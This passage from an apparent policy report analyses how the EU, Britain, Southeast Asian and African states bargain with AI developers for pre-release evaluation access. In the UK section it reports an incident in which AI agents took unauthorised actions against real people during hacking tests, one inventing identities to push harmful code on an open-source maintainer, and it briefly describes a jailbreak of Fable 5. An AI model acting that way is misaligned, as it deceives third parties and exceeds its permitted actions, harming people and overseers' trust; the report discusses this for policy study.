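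The AI Office evidently still had questions. According to Constantin, its requests for information included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. ENISA was unlikely to find that out by using Mythos 5 to look for software flaws.

### Why access came in September

Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Glasswing at the end of May and had turned on the agency's access by 10 September. The two decisions may have had different causes.

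The EU's new legal powers probably don't explain the September date, even though they had started less than six weeks earlier and Regnier had said in May that the Commission would use them if it had to. Anthropic made its offer two months before the powers took effect. It also withheld its newest version and gave access to an agency that doesn't hold the powers, whereas a company trying to head off an order from the AI Office would more likely have given the model to that office.

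The powers may still have influenced the negotiation before they took effect. A developer that expects a compulsory evaluation in August can gain by offering something milder in May, on terms it has helped to write. Defensive access for ENISA fits that description fairly well. On this reading, the AI Act helped the EU get access, but less than the Act entitles it to demand. The Commission's public talk of recalling models over the AI agents' attacks played no part, since it began a day after Regnier had confirmed ENISA's access.

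The end of the US restriction explains more. While the order was in force, Anthropic could not lawfully give a foreign agency Mythos 5, whatever Brussels offered or threatened, and the Commission itself linked the ban to the lack of access. But Washington withdrew the order within three weeks, and ENISA got access about ten weeks later. The order therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the time between the offer and the September announcement. The talks over terms probably account for most of the rest, unless Anthropic needed separate clearance to supply foreign governments.

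Competition from OpenAI explains the May offer better than it explains the September access. Anthropic invited ENISA into Glasswing about three weeks after OpenAI's offer became public, while the Commission was praising OpenAI and complaining about Anthropic. By September the pressure would have been weaker, because ENISA already had GPT-6 Astra and could do much of its defensive work without Anthropic.

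The model's wider release made access less risky to grant. In May, only a small group had Mythos Preview, so a leak would have spread a rare ability. By September, Anthropic had been supplying Mythos 5 to approved partners for three months, had sold the same underlying model to the public with safeguards, and had released a successor, so one more careful user added little risk. The lower risk would also explain why ENISA got Mythos 5 and not 5.1, but it can't explain the original offer, which came before any of those releases.

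The timing best fits an explanation in which the US restriction ended and slow talks followed, over terms that mattered less to Anthropic as the model aged. The August powers may have sped up those talks, but no public evidence shows that they did. The effect of market size is even harder to isolate. The EU's market probably helps explain why Anthropic kept meeting the Commission and why OpenAI was eager to step in. But the Commission never publicly threatened Anthropic's sales over Mythos, so the case provides little evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a real threat of exclusion.

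The letters between the Commission and Anthropic from July to September would largely show how much the EU's legal powers helped ENISA get access. Those powers deserve much of the credit if the Commission wrote that it would open an Article 92 evaluation unless ENISA got the model, but little if the letters are about data handling and waiting for answers from Washington. The access agreement itself would show what ENISA may do with Mythos 5, whether it may pass its findings to the AI Office, and whether the US government attached conditions. EU law lets citizens request such documents, though the institutions can refuse to protect public security or a company's commercial interests, and could plausibly cite both here.

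## Britain's early access and the US export order of June 2026

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release in April 2026, although Britain is a much smaller market for Anthropic than the EU. No other government body outside the US received the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile. Britain's economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's. By the method used earlier for the three regions, British customers bring Anthropic roughly $1.3 billion a year, about as much as Southeast Asia's, compared with $7 billion from the EU. Britain also had no law that could compel Anthropic to hand over a model.

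Two months later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, and neither Britain's record nor the EU's market got them an exception.

### What UK AISI tested and published

UK AISI published its results six days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the 32-step attack described earlier, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck among the ordinary office computers on that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

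The institute then tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their June launch, a minister said in a House of Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). UK AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. In January the government declined to confirm which developers had given it early access, saying it does not give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

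### What Britain had instead of a large market

UK AISI has about 100 staff, many from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies, and £360 million in government funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), will receive about $10 million this year. The British testers recently broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They report such flaws to the developer, which can then fix them, so developers also benefit from granting access.

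The institute also had existing ties to developers. It grew out of a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its co-founder Ian Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic, though he sold his stake after joining. By September 2025 Anthropic was giving government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Anthropic changed its defences in response to the researchers' findings.

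Britain also had close ties with the US government. In April 2024 the two countries' institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, as the AI Security Institute announced. Later that year they jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. These ties probably helped Britain in the spring of 2026, when the White House was resisting wider access to Mythos.

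The evidence for secure handling is more mixed. UK AISI works with the security services, and its interim director at the time came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. But on 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine hacking test, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations. Ticong counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in all but two of them. In one case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. The code was rejected and investigators found no real-world harm, but a developer would have had less reason to trust UK AISI with its next model in August than in April.

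### Did Britain get access by asking for less?

Harry Law, who called the EU AI Office an "unknown quantity", also suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic wanted to minimise "leak risk and bureaucratic drag". The mention of bureaucracy suggests a less flattering explanation, that Britain got access because it asked for less. UK AISI cannot fine a developer or delay a launch, and developers do not tell it how they train their models. One peer complained in the Lords debate that Anthropic had released Fable 5 even though UK AISI had found ways round its safeguards. An evaluation by the AI Office, by contrast, could end in a fine once the office's powers took effect in August.

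Britain asked to test unreleased models with their safeguards off, which is one of the more technically burdensome levels of evaluation access. It let the developer decide what to do after the test, which reduced the legal risk of granting access but not the risk of a leak.

Modest demands can't fully explain Britain's early access. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, and Schwab and colleagues found that almost all such bodies lack the power to act on their findings. Yet none of these six got Mythos Preview for safety testing. ENISA also cannot fine developers under the AI Act, and it waited five months for access. OpenAI, meanwhile, offered the AI Office a model even though the office was due to gain enforcement powers.

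UK AISI's skill and record therefore seem to have mattered more than its lack of legal power. But the lack of power probably helped it build that record, because developers had little to fear from it in 2023. The AI Office has to build its record while having the power to punish the companies it tests, which may make them more guarded. It is harder to judge how much Britain's ties with Washington contributed, because American officials have not explained why they tolerated British access to Mythos Preview.

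### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, even an Anthropic employee in the US, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

The stated reason was that the technology could reach a foreign military or spy agency, according to a news report republished by Rep. Liccardo's office. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic said the technique had revealed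 only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government offered no public explanation at the time, so most of what outsiders know about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down.

Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

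The order's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown points out that the department had long advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. The rules cited in the letter concern military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Neither the legal doubts nor the lawsuit helped foreign users in June, because Anthropic complied at once.

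### No exemption for Britain or the EU

The British government spent the following weekend asking the White House to restore British access. An anonymous source close to Donald Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. No exemption followed. Exempting all British users would have required Anthropic to check nationality, which it couldn't yet do. Exempting only UK AISI's testers would have been much easier, but none of the reports mentions such a request.

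The EU also had to negotiate with Washington. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported the talks on 25 June but did not give a result. It listed ENISA among the organisations that the order cut off. ENISA was still waiting for the model, so it had probably lost only an offer of access.

UK AISI almost certainly lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although no public source confirms it. The order had no known exception for evaluators, and Anthropic had disabled the models for all users. On 16 June the minister in the Lords described both models as unavailable worldwide and spoke of the institute's tests in the past tense. UK AISI kept its earlier results and could presumably still test other Claude models. It had Mythos 5 again by late July, when the incident with the unauthorised agents occurred. It had finished its tests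 before launch, so it probably missed a few weeks of follow-up work.

### How Anthropic got the order lifted

The Commerce Department first relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the organisations it could now supply as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

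In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic added classifiers that blocked more hacking-related requests but also sent some routine coding to a weaker model. It also promised to give the US government access to models and safeguards before release, share information about jailbreaks and provide staff for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. Other things may have helped, including an open letter from more than 80 cybersecurity leaders and a meeting between Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit. British and European lobbying may have contributed too, but all the known concessions addressed American concerns.

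The US government stopped a developer's sales and, within 18 days, had a promise of testing before release. A bloc with market leverage would like to do the same. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing Fable 5 and was expanding that cooperation. Still, the episode suggests that threatening to stop sales can work when a government can stop them everywhere and has shown that it will.

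### Washington's request in September

The US also restrained developers without giving them direct orders. In June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that an executive order that month provided for a "voluntary" preview of the most advanced models, in which the US government would get access before any other trusted partner.

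This approach began to affect UK AISI in September. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from UK AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American officials had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

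| Model | Release in 2026 | Did UK AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Yes |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |

The July incident is another possible explanation for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests after it. The official also told Politico that US policy had been to review every new frontier model first, yet OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra in the same weeks. American officials may have already finished reviewing that model, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied. The US government's wishes were still probably the main reason, since the July incident does not easily explain why OpenAI received the same request, and Anthropic's announcement mentioned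 coordinating with the government to expand access.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep its early access after all. He said Britain had worked closely with the US to secure it, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). By 1 December the institute had published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its hacking safeguards disabled (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). It is unclear whether those tests began before the model's release in November.

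### What the veto does to the bargaining model

In the bargaining model, a developer grants access when p × L > C, which assumes that it is free to do so. If it needs its home government's permission, a threat to its sales can only give it a reason to ask. Suppose asking costs K in lobbying, concessions and lost goodwill, and succeeds with probability m. Success lets the developer pay C and avoid an expected loss of p × L, so asking is worthwhile when

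m × (p × L − C) > K

In the example of ten small states acting together, p × L was $40 million and C was $10 million, so permission would be worth $30 million. A developer that sees a one in ten chance of getting permission should spend up to $3 million trying. If the government can't be persuaded, m is zero and the size of the bloc's market makes no difference.

The EU faces the same difficulty, despite the size of its market. On the lower estimate, a year's ban would cost Anthropic $3 billion, so a one in ten chance of a ban is an expected loss of $300 million. If access costs $10 million and m is again one in ten, it is worth spending up to $29 million to persuade Washington. But pressing too hard could provoke a new order. At its third-quarter sales, losing a tenth of its revenue for 18 days would cost Anthropic about $330 million, or $140 million in profit if its computing costs fell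 in proportion. Even a one in four chance of losing that profit would outweigh the $29 million. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a developer could take a European threat seriously and still not press Washington.

The veto also makes the bloc's threat less credible. If the bloc bans a developer for obeying the developer's own government, it gives up the model with little prospect of getting access in return. Members of the European Parliament met a version of this problem when they questioned Anthropic in July. The company's representative, Donny Greenberg, answered that it would keep working with the US government towards a more predictable framework, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

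A bloc has more leverage against a veto like September's than against one like June's. The June order had already stopped foreign sales of the two best models, so a bloc could have threatened only sales of the older ones. In September Anthropic could still sell its generally available models abroad, and a threat to those sales would have given the company a reason to argue in Washington for foreign evaluators.

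The alternative is to bargain directly with the home government, as Britain did twice. In June it wanted an exception to a security order, while in the autumn it wanted to keep an existing arrangement for one trusted laboratory, which was easier to grant. The former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that UK AISI has more testing capacity than CAISI. This may also have helped, since American officials stood to lose by excluding it. The terms of the October agreement are not public.

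A bloc without such a laboratory could instead try to use its market as leverage with the US government, which has an interest in American companies' exports. But in June 2026, that government was willing to stop all foreign sales of two leading models for 18 days.

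## Southeast Asian states bargaining one by one

Since 2024, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Singapore have each dealt with foreign technology companies on their own. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked products, Vietnam passed a law and Singapore signed a cooperation agreement. They obtained investment, changes to a chatbot and some information, but none is publicly known to have obtained evaluation access to a frontier model. This is weak evidence that the region can't get such access, because only Singapore is known to have sought it, and it did so without making threats.

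| State | What it did | What it obtained | Evaluation access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Barred the iPhone 16 from late 2024 until a deal in February 2025 | Money, as local investment | Not relevant |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok in January 2026, for about three weeks and 12 days | Changed behaviour and promises | None |
| Vietnam | Applied its AI law from 1 March 2026 | Information and a local contact | None known |
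| Singapore | Signed a memorandum with Microsoft on 12 June 2026 | Information, as shared test methods | Still exploring |

### Indonesia's ban on the iPhone 16

Indonesia has had a 40% local content rule for smartphones since 2017. Samsung and Oppo built assembly plants there, while Apple chose to invest in software and education programmes. In late 2024 regulators decided that Apple had invested less than it promised and blocked sales of the iPhone 16, according to BenarNews' *Apple strikes deal with Indonesia, secures future market access for iPhones*.

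Apple offered to invest another $100 million, but this did not end the ban. The company then pledged $1 billion, and President Prabowo Subianto told his ministers to accept, but the industry ministry wanted more. Fortune (2025) reported that on 8 January 2025 the industry minister, Agus Gumiwang Kartasasmita, objected that a planned factory for AirTags, Apple's tracking devices, would make an accessory rather than a phone part. He told Apple that the next step was up to the company.

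Apple and Indonesia signed a memorandum on 26 February. Apple promised $160 million in cash, plus a research centre, and its supplier Luxshare was to build a $150 million AirTag factory near Singapore. Excluding the research centre, these commitments total $310 million. That is much less than $1 billion, but about three times the roughly $95 million Apple had previously invested, according to a government figure cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Reaches Pact With Indonesia to End iPhone Sales Ban*.

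Indonesia's threat was credible because the ban did Indonesians little harm. They could buy a Samsung or Oppo phone instead, probably one assembled locally. A ban on a frontier model would be harder to sustain if Indonesian companies had no equally good substitute.

The ministry expects Apple's new factory to supply 65% of the world's AirTags, so some of the concession was an ordinary investment that happened to be in Indonesia. Still, $160 million is 16 times the $10 million assumed earlier as the direct cost of serving an evaluator. If Apple would pay that much to sell phones in one Southeast Asian country, the direct cost of testing is unlikely to stop an AI developer. The risk of a leak and the attitude of the US government are more serious obstacles, and Apple faced neither when it agreed to build the factory.

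### What Grok's owner conceded

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block it. Malaysia followed within a day, and the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, according to Trajano's *Grok* (2026), a commentary from a research institute in Singapore. All three governments said they would restore access once xAI had better safeguards.

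Malaysia settled first. Its communications regulator had already warned X, Musk's social network, which relied mainly on users to report abusive images. Officials met X's representatives on 21 January and lifted the restriction two days later, after X confirmed that it had put the required measures in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026).

Indonesia waited until 1 February to allow Grok again, after X made written commitments. In a letter to the communications minister, X promised to strengthen Grok's technical safeguards, restrict some features, enforce its policies more strictly and set up incident response procedures. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes an official who called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and warned that the ministry could block Grok again.

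Neither government is reported to have asked to examine the model, and neither needed to for this purpose, because an official with an ordinary account can ask Grok to undress someone in a photograph and see whether it refuses. A government that blocked a chatbot because it might help hackers could not check for that risk as easily.

It is also hard to tell how much the bans contributed, because Britain was investigating Grok in the same weeks and X had good reasons to tighten its safeguards everywhere. The bans probably sped up the changes, since X negotiated directly with both governments. As with OpenAI in Italy, though, the changes were easy for X to make, and other regulators wanted them too.

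### What Vietnam's law requires of foreign providers

On 27 February 2026, two days before Vietnam's AI law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked the government for an 18-month moratorium. The US industry group, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, said companies needed more time to comply. Vietnam went ahead on 1 March (Kashyap, 2026, *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*), but systems already in use have 12 months to comply, or 18 if they are in healthcare, education or finance. A foreign company whose software was already in Vietnamese hospitals therefore has until September 2027, about as long as the CCIA had requested for everyone.

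Vietnam's AI law sorts systems by the harm they could do, as the EU's does, and sets stricter rules on documentation, testing, monitoring and human oversight for the riskier ones. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must keep a contact point in the country. If the system needs a certificate before use, the provider must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

Kashyap doesn't mention any power for the government to test a general-purpose model itself, as the AI Office can under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. The certificates might involve some testing, but they apply to high-risk systems, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool. They would probably not show whether the underlying model can help someone attack a power grid. So Vietnam gets useful documents and a contact person, but not access to evaluate the models.

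Kashyap points out that the regulator may struggle to reach a foreign supplier that ignores the law, but can hold the Vietnamese bank or hospital that chose the supplier's model responsible for checking it. Kashyap wants such institutions to run their own tests in local languages and to write supplier duties into their contracts, including notice of model updates and cooperation with inspections. A supplier that refuses may lose a customer, which gives each buyer a little market leverage without a government ban. However, a bank in Hanoi is unlikely to persuade a frontier developer to switch off a model's safeguards.

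### Singapore's agreement with Microsoft

Singapore and Microsoft agreed to explore access to frontier models, to develop ways to test AI models, including for safety in different languages, and to exchange information on good practice. The memorandum did not itself give Singapore a model to test.

Lee reports that Microsoft had signed similar agreements with UK AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart. Singapore's small market is unlikely to explain why it got comparable terms. The country's regulator has experience running joint tests, and Microsoft can use findings about Asian languages to improve the products it sells in Asia.

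Within hours of the agreement, the US export order led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Microsoft's right to resell Anthropic's models could not have helped Singapore's testers until the order ended. Microsoft could offer Singapore its own models without asking another developer, but the regulator acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading frontier developer in the way that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are.

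### Why there has been no ASEAN demand

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has eleven members, does not appear to have ever asked a developer for access to a model. In June 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, set out plans for her country's turn as ASEAN chair in 2027, and they do not include such a request either. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that she wants to help small businesses adopt AI, invest in shared language models and governance toolkits, ease cross-border data transfers, and bring members' approaches to AI governance closer together. ASEAN was also due in November to sign an agreement on common rules for digital trade.

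These plans could eventually support a regional evaluator, since members that agree on how to govern AI would more easily agree on what to test. But the plans treat developers as suppliers whose products the region should use more. Teo also warned against a narrow view of "AI sovereignty", because most countries cannot realistically own every layer of the technology from chips to applications.

ASEAN would struggle to threaten a joint ban. It has no common AI law and no equivalent of the European Commission to enforce one. It normally decides by consensus, so one government could prevent a ban. The states that blocked Grok used national powers they had already applied to pornography and gambling sites.

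ASEAN's members also have very different amounts at stake. A ban on Claude would disrupt Singapore far more than Laos, because Singapore's use per person is heavy. Singapore is also the member most likely to get access without threatening a ban.

The Grok episode came closest to joint action. Three governments objected to the same feature and acted within six days of each other, but Malaysia let Grok back in nine days before Indonesia did. This may not have hurt Indonesia much, because X had already confirmed its new safeguards to Malaysia. But if a developer strongly resisted a demand, a government that settled early would weaken the others' position. Trajano argues that ASEAN should agree on what it expects of AI companies, including risk assessments and talks with regulators before a product enters the market. Trajano warns that without common standards, people may remain unprotected wherever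 safeguards are weakest.

Southeast Asian governments have recently seen how much they can gain from separate trade deals. By July 2026 Malaysia's exports faced a US tariff of 10%, lower than its regional rivals' rates, according to *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026). That month Cambodia's deputy prime minister, Sun Chanthol, said that only Cambodia, Malaysia, Indonesia and Bangladesh could sell the US set quantities of clothing and textiles tariff-free for three years, if they used American raw materials (Agence Kampuchea Presse, *Cambodia Among Four Countries Eligible for Three-Year Zero Tariff*, 2026). All four had signed trade agreements with Washington. A Cambodian garment factory can now undercut one in a neighbouring country without such a deal, which gives the Cambodian government a strong reason not to risk the arrangement for a regional AI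 laboratory.

### What the US trade agreements forbid

Agreements on Reciprocal Trade with the US restrict what three Southeast Asian governments may demand from American technology companies. Malaysia signed one on 26 October 2025 and Indonesia signed one on 19 February 2026, while Cambodia concluded one in late 2025. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) lists ten such agreements worldwide, none with another Southeast Asian state.

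All three bar the government from demanding source code as a condition for doing business in its territory. They mention algorithms only in an exception, but the ban also covers "other proprietary knowledge", which would normally include an unpublished algorithm.

The ban covers more than code. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*, as published by Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, bars Malaysia from making American companies "provide access to a particular technology" in return for permission to operate. A rule that a developer must let a regional evaluator test its model or stop selling arguably does that. A developer facing this threat could complain to Washington that it breaks a treaty.

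The exceptions leave some room:

- **Specific cases.** In all three countries, a regulator or court may require a company to hand over source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action. It must protect what it receives.
- **Government purchases.** Malaysia and Indonesia may still set such conditions when the government itself is the customer. Cambodia's text has no such exception.
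- **Infrastructure and finance.** Malaysia may require access to software used in critical infrastructure if it needs this to keep the infrastructure working. It may also take measures to protect the soundness of its banks and payment systems.

A law that let a regulator examine one model after an incident would therefore be legally safer than one that required testing before every release. But it might still not give the regulator access to the model's weights, the part that matters. The ban on demanding "a particular technology" seems broad enough to cover weights, while the exception for investigations may be too narrow to include them, because weights are learned numbers and it is doubtful whether they count as source code or as an algorithm expressed in it.

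Malaysia's exception for finance looks more promising. If its central bank feared that a new model could break into payment systems, Malaysia could argue that testing the model was a measure to keep those systems safe. No government has yet tried this argument, and no independent court would settle it. Under the Malaysian agreement, a side that believes the other has broken the rules should seek consultations where practicable, and can then act under its own law. The US could respond by raising tariffs, so American officials' reading of the clause would matter more to Malaysia than the best legal reading.

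Other promises would complicate a regional approach. Malaysia must consult the US before entering a digital trade agreement that endangers essential US interests. It also agreed to align with all unilateral US export controls. If Washington repeated its June 2026 order, that agreement would commit Malaysia to supporting controls that cut off its own testers.

The agreements also take away some of the leverage that individual states have already used. Indonesia promised to exempt American companies from local content rules like the one it had used against Apple. Malaysia promised to stop making American social media and cloud companies pay 6% of their Malaysian revenue into a domestic fund.

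Indonesia, Malaysia and Cambodia account for nearly half of Southeast Asia's GDP. If they left a joint ban to honour these agreements, the region's L would fall by about the same proportion. Giving access to a model without safeguards was assumed earlier to cost the developer $500 million. On the lower estimate of Anthropic's profits, avoiding the smaller ban would not justify that cost, even if all the remaining members were certain to impose it.

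### Promises that mostly do not bind yet

Each agreement takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures and notify each other. Malaysia had not ratified its agreement by mid-July 2026. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said at the time that the government would assess it and involve members of parliament before deciding (The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026)). Five opposition members had gone to court over the agreement, and the government was trying to have the case struck out.

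Indonesia put off ratification in March while it prepared its defence against new US investigations into unfair trade practices, according to Juwita (2026) in *Indonesia puts off ratifying ART as US opens trade probes*. The law firm DFDL notes in *US Indonesia Trade Deal* that Indonesia has not yet confirmed completing its procedures. In September 2026, Apple's newest phones, including the iPhone Duo, were still getting certificates of 40% local content, according to CNN Indonesia's *Kantongi TKDN, Kapan iPhone Duo hingga 18 Pro Max Rilis di Indonesia?* (2026). Apple evidently still needed those certificates despite the exemption for American companies.

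Cambodia's status is less clear. In July its deputy prime minister said Cambodia was the first country in the region to conclude the agreement, but he did not say whether it was in force.

The tariff threat that led to these agreements has also changed. Indonesia signed to secure a 19% tariff when the US was threatening 32%, but American courts have since undercut the legal authority for the higher rate. The Indonesian Cabinet Secretariat's *Indonesia-United States Agreement Continues Despite U.S Supreme Court Ruling on Tariffs* records the government's position that a bilateral deal has its own process and would go ahead anyway.

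Malaysia and Indonesia therefore probably remain free, for now, to require evaluation access by law, but doing so would be risky. The United States can impose tariffs under other laws. Malaysia's 10% rate depends on labour reforms it has promised but not yet carried out, and a separate US investigation into industrial overcapacity could raise the rate. A government in that position has good reason not to make a rule it agreed in writing to avoid, even if the agreement never takes effect.

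### Does the region need frontier access?

Writing in The Straits Times in 2026, Zenobia Chan argues in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* that most people and organisations in the region have little use for the best model. Small companies and public agencies care more about price than about small differences in test scores. A cheap model that reads English well but Khmer badly may be useless in a Cambodian clinic. Customers also need a supply that no foreign government or company will interrupt, and they need to be able to change supplier without rebuilding their systems. Chan expects governments to combine American and Chinese technology, including open-weight models, rather than depend on one country.

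If Chan is right, a joint threat to ban American models would risk the reliable supply the region most needs to gain testing access that few of its people would notice. Evaluators' time might also be better spent on the cheap models that Southeast Asian banks and hospitals use. Many of these are open-weight, so evaluators can test them without the developer's permission.

The argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a model can harm a country even if nobody there uses it. A criminal abroad could use a stolen or poorly protected frontier model to attack a bank in Jakarta, whether or not the bank was a customer of the developer. In April 2026, Singapore's cybersecurity agency urged companies to fix serious software flaws after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that Singaporeans could not buy.

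Southeast Asian governments need warning of such dangers, but they may get it from results published by other evaluators, such as UK AISI. Those results are less likely to cover fraud in Tagalog or dangerous requests in Burmese. Evaluators can do much of the testing for these with a paid account and higher usage limits, which a developer might grant without being threatened.

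## African states and the case for a joint demand

Southeast Asian governments could threaten products that their citizens were already using, while the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) was still trying to get access to one. In September 2026, its Ministry of Digital Economy announced that Claude and its API were officially available in the country, after what it called "official outreach" to Anthropic. Mbaya (2026) explains in *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* that until then, Congolese people who opened Claude saw a notice that it wasn't available in their region.

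The ministry hasn't said what it asked for or offered, and Anthropic hasn't said what changed. A Congolese organisation, CENSWEB, had started a public campaign called "Claude for DRC" a few weeks earlier, so the ministry's approach may not be why Anthropic acted. The company may have been planning the launch anyway. Nothing suggests that the ministry made a threat.

Some Congolese had already been using Claude through virtual private networks, which Mbaya reads as a breach of Anthropic's terms. To pay, they needed a foreign card or a friend abroad. An individual might accept the risk and inconvenience, but a government could hardly build a testing programme on accounts that Anthropic could close. Before September, the DRC therefore lacked even the lowest level of evaluation access, an ordinary paid account.

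### Countries with no sales to threaten

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* omitted nine of Africa's 54 UN members: the Central African Republic, the DRC, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan. Anthropic has since added one of them. Unless it has added others, the remaining eight still don't have Claude. These eight have about 250 million people, roughly a sixth of Africa's population. They include Ethiopia, where the African Union has its headquarters, so a regional evaluator working from the Union's offices in Addis Ababa could not properly open a Claude account.

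OpenAI is easier to access. By June 2026, its *ChatGPT Supported Countries* listed all 54 African states, so an American developer could evidently find a way to serve the DRC. But testers would normally use the API, and their country must also be on OpenAI's separate list for that.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives "legal, regulatory, and security risks" as general reasons for excluding places. Anthropic has not said which of these applied to the DRC. Mbaya contrasts this with its response to the US export order in June, when it promptly explained why it had suspended two models. She argues that a ministry can't work towards unpublished criteria.

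A state that cannot yet buy a product cannot threaten to stop buying it, so its L in the bargaining model is zero. It can offer future sales instead, but Anthropic had already chosen to go without them, which suggests it didn't value them highly.

In an African bloc, states where Claude is unavailable would have little reason to vote against a ban on it, because they would lose nothing, but their participation would not add to Anthropic's losses. Anthropic could also easily win them over by opening the service there, as it did in the DRC. They would matter more in a dispute with OpenAI, which has customers there to lose.

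Anthropic reserves the right to refuse organisations whose majority owners come from unsupported countries, which could complicate the choice of who owns the evaluator. An evaluator owned equally by all 54 African states would pass easily. One owned by the members of IGAD, the regional bloc for the Horn of Africa, might fail if Anthropic applied the rule to public bodies, because most of those members were missing from the April list of supported countries.

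### Nigeria's fines and Meta's warning

Nigeria had much more leverage over Meta. DW's *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million over data violations* (2024) reports that more than 50 million Nigerians were using the company's WhatsApp. In July 2024 Nigeria's competition and consumer regulator, the FCCPC, fined Meta $220 million for abusing its market dominance and sharing Nigerians' personal data without permission. African Business' *Meta’s Nigerian future in doubt after $280m fines* (2025) notes that the advertising regulator imposed a further $37.5 million for unapproved advertising. In February 2025 the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) added $32.8 million over privacy, bringing the total to about $290 million.

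Meta appealed against the largest fine and lost. On 25 April 2025 a tribunal sided with the regulator on nearly all the contested issues, according to the FCCPC (2025), and Meta had until the end of June to comply. Meta warned in court papers that it might have to "effectively shut down the Facebook and Instagram services in Nigeria". Vanguard, citing the BBC, notes that the filing didn't mention WhatsApp and that Meta mainly complained about the NDPC, which it accused of misreading the law.

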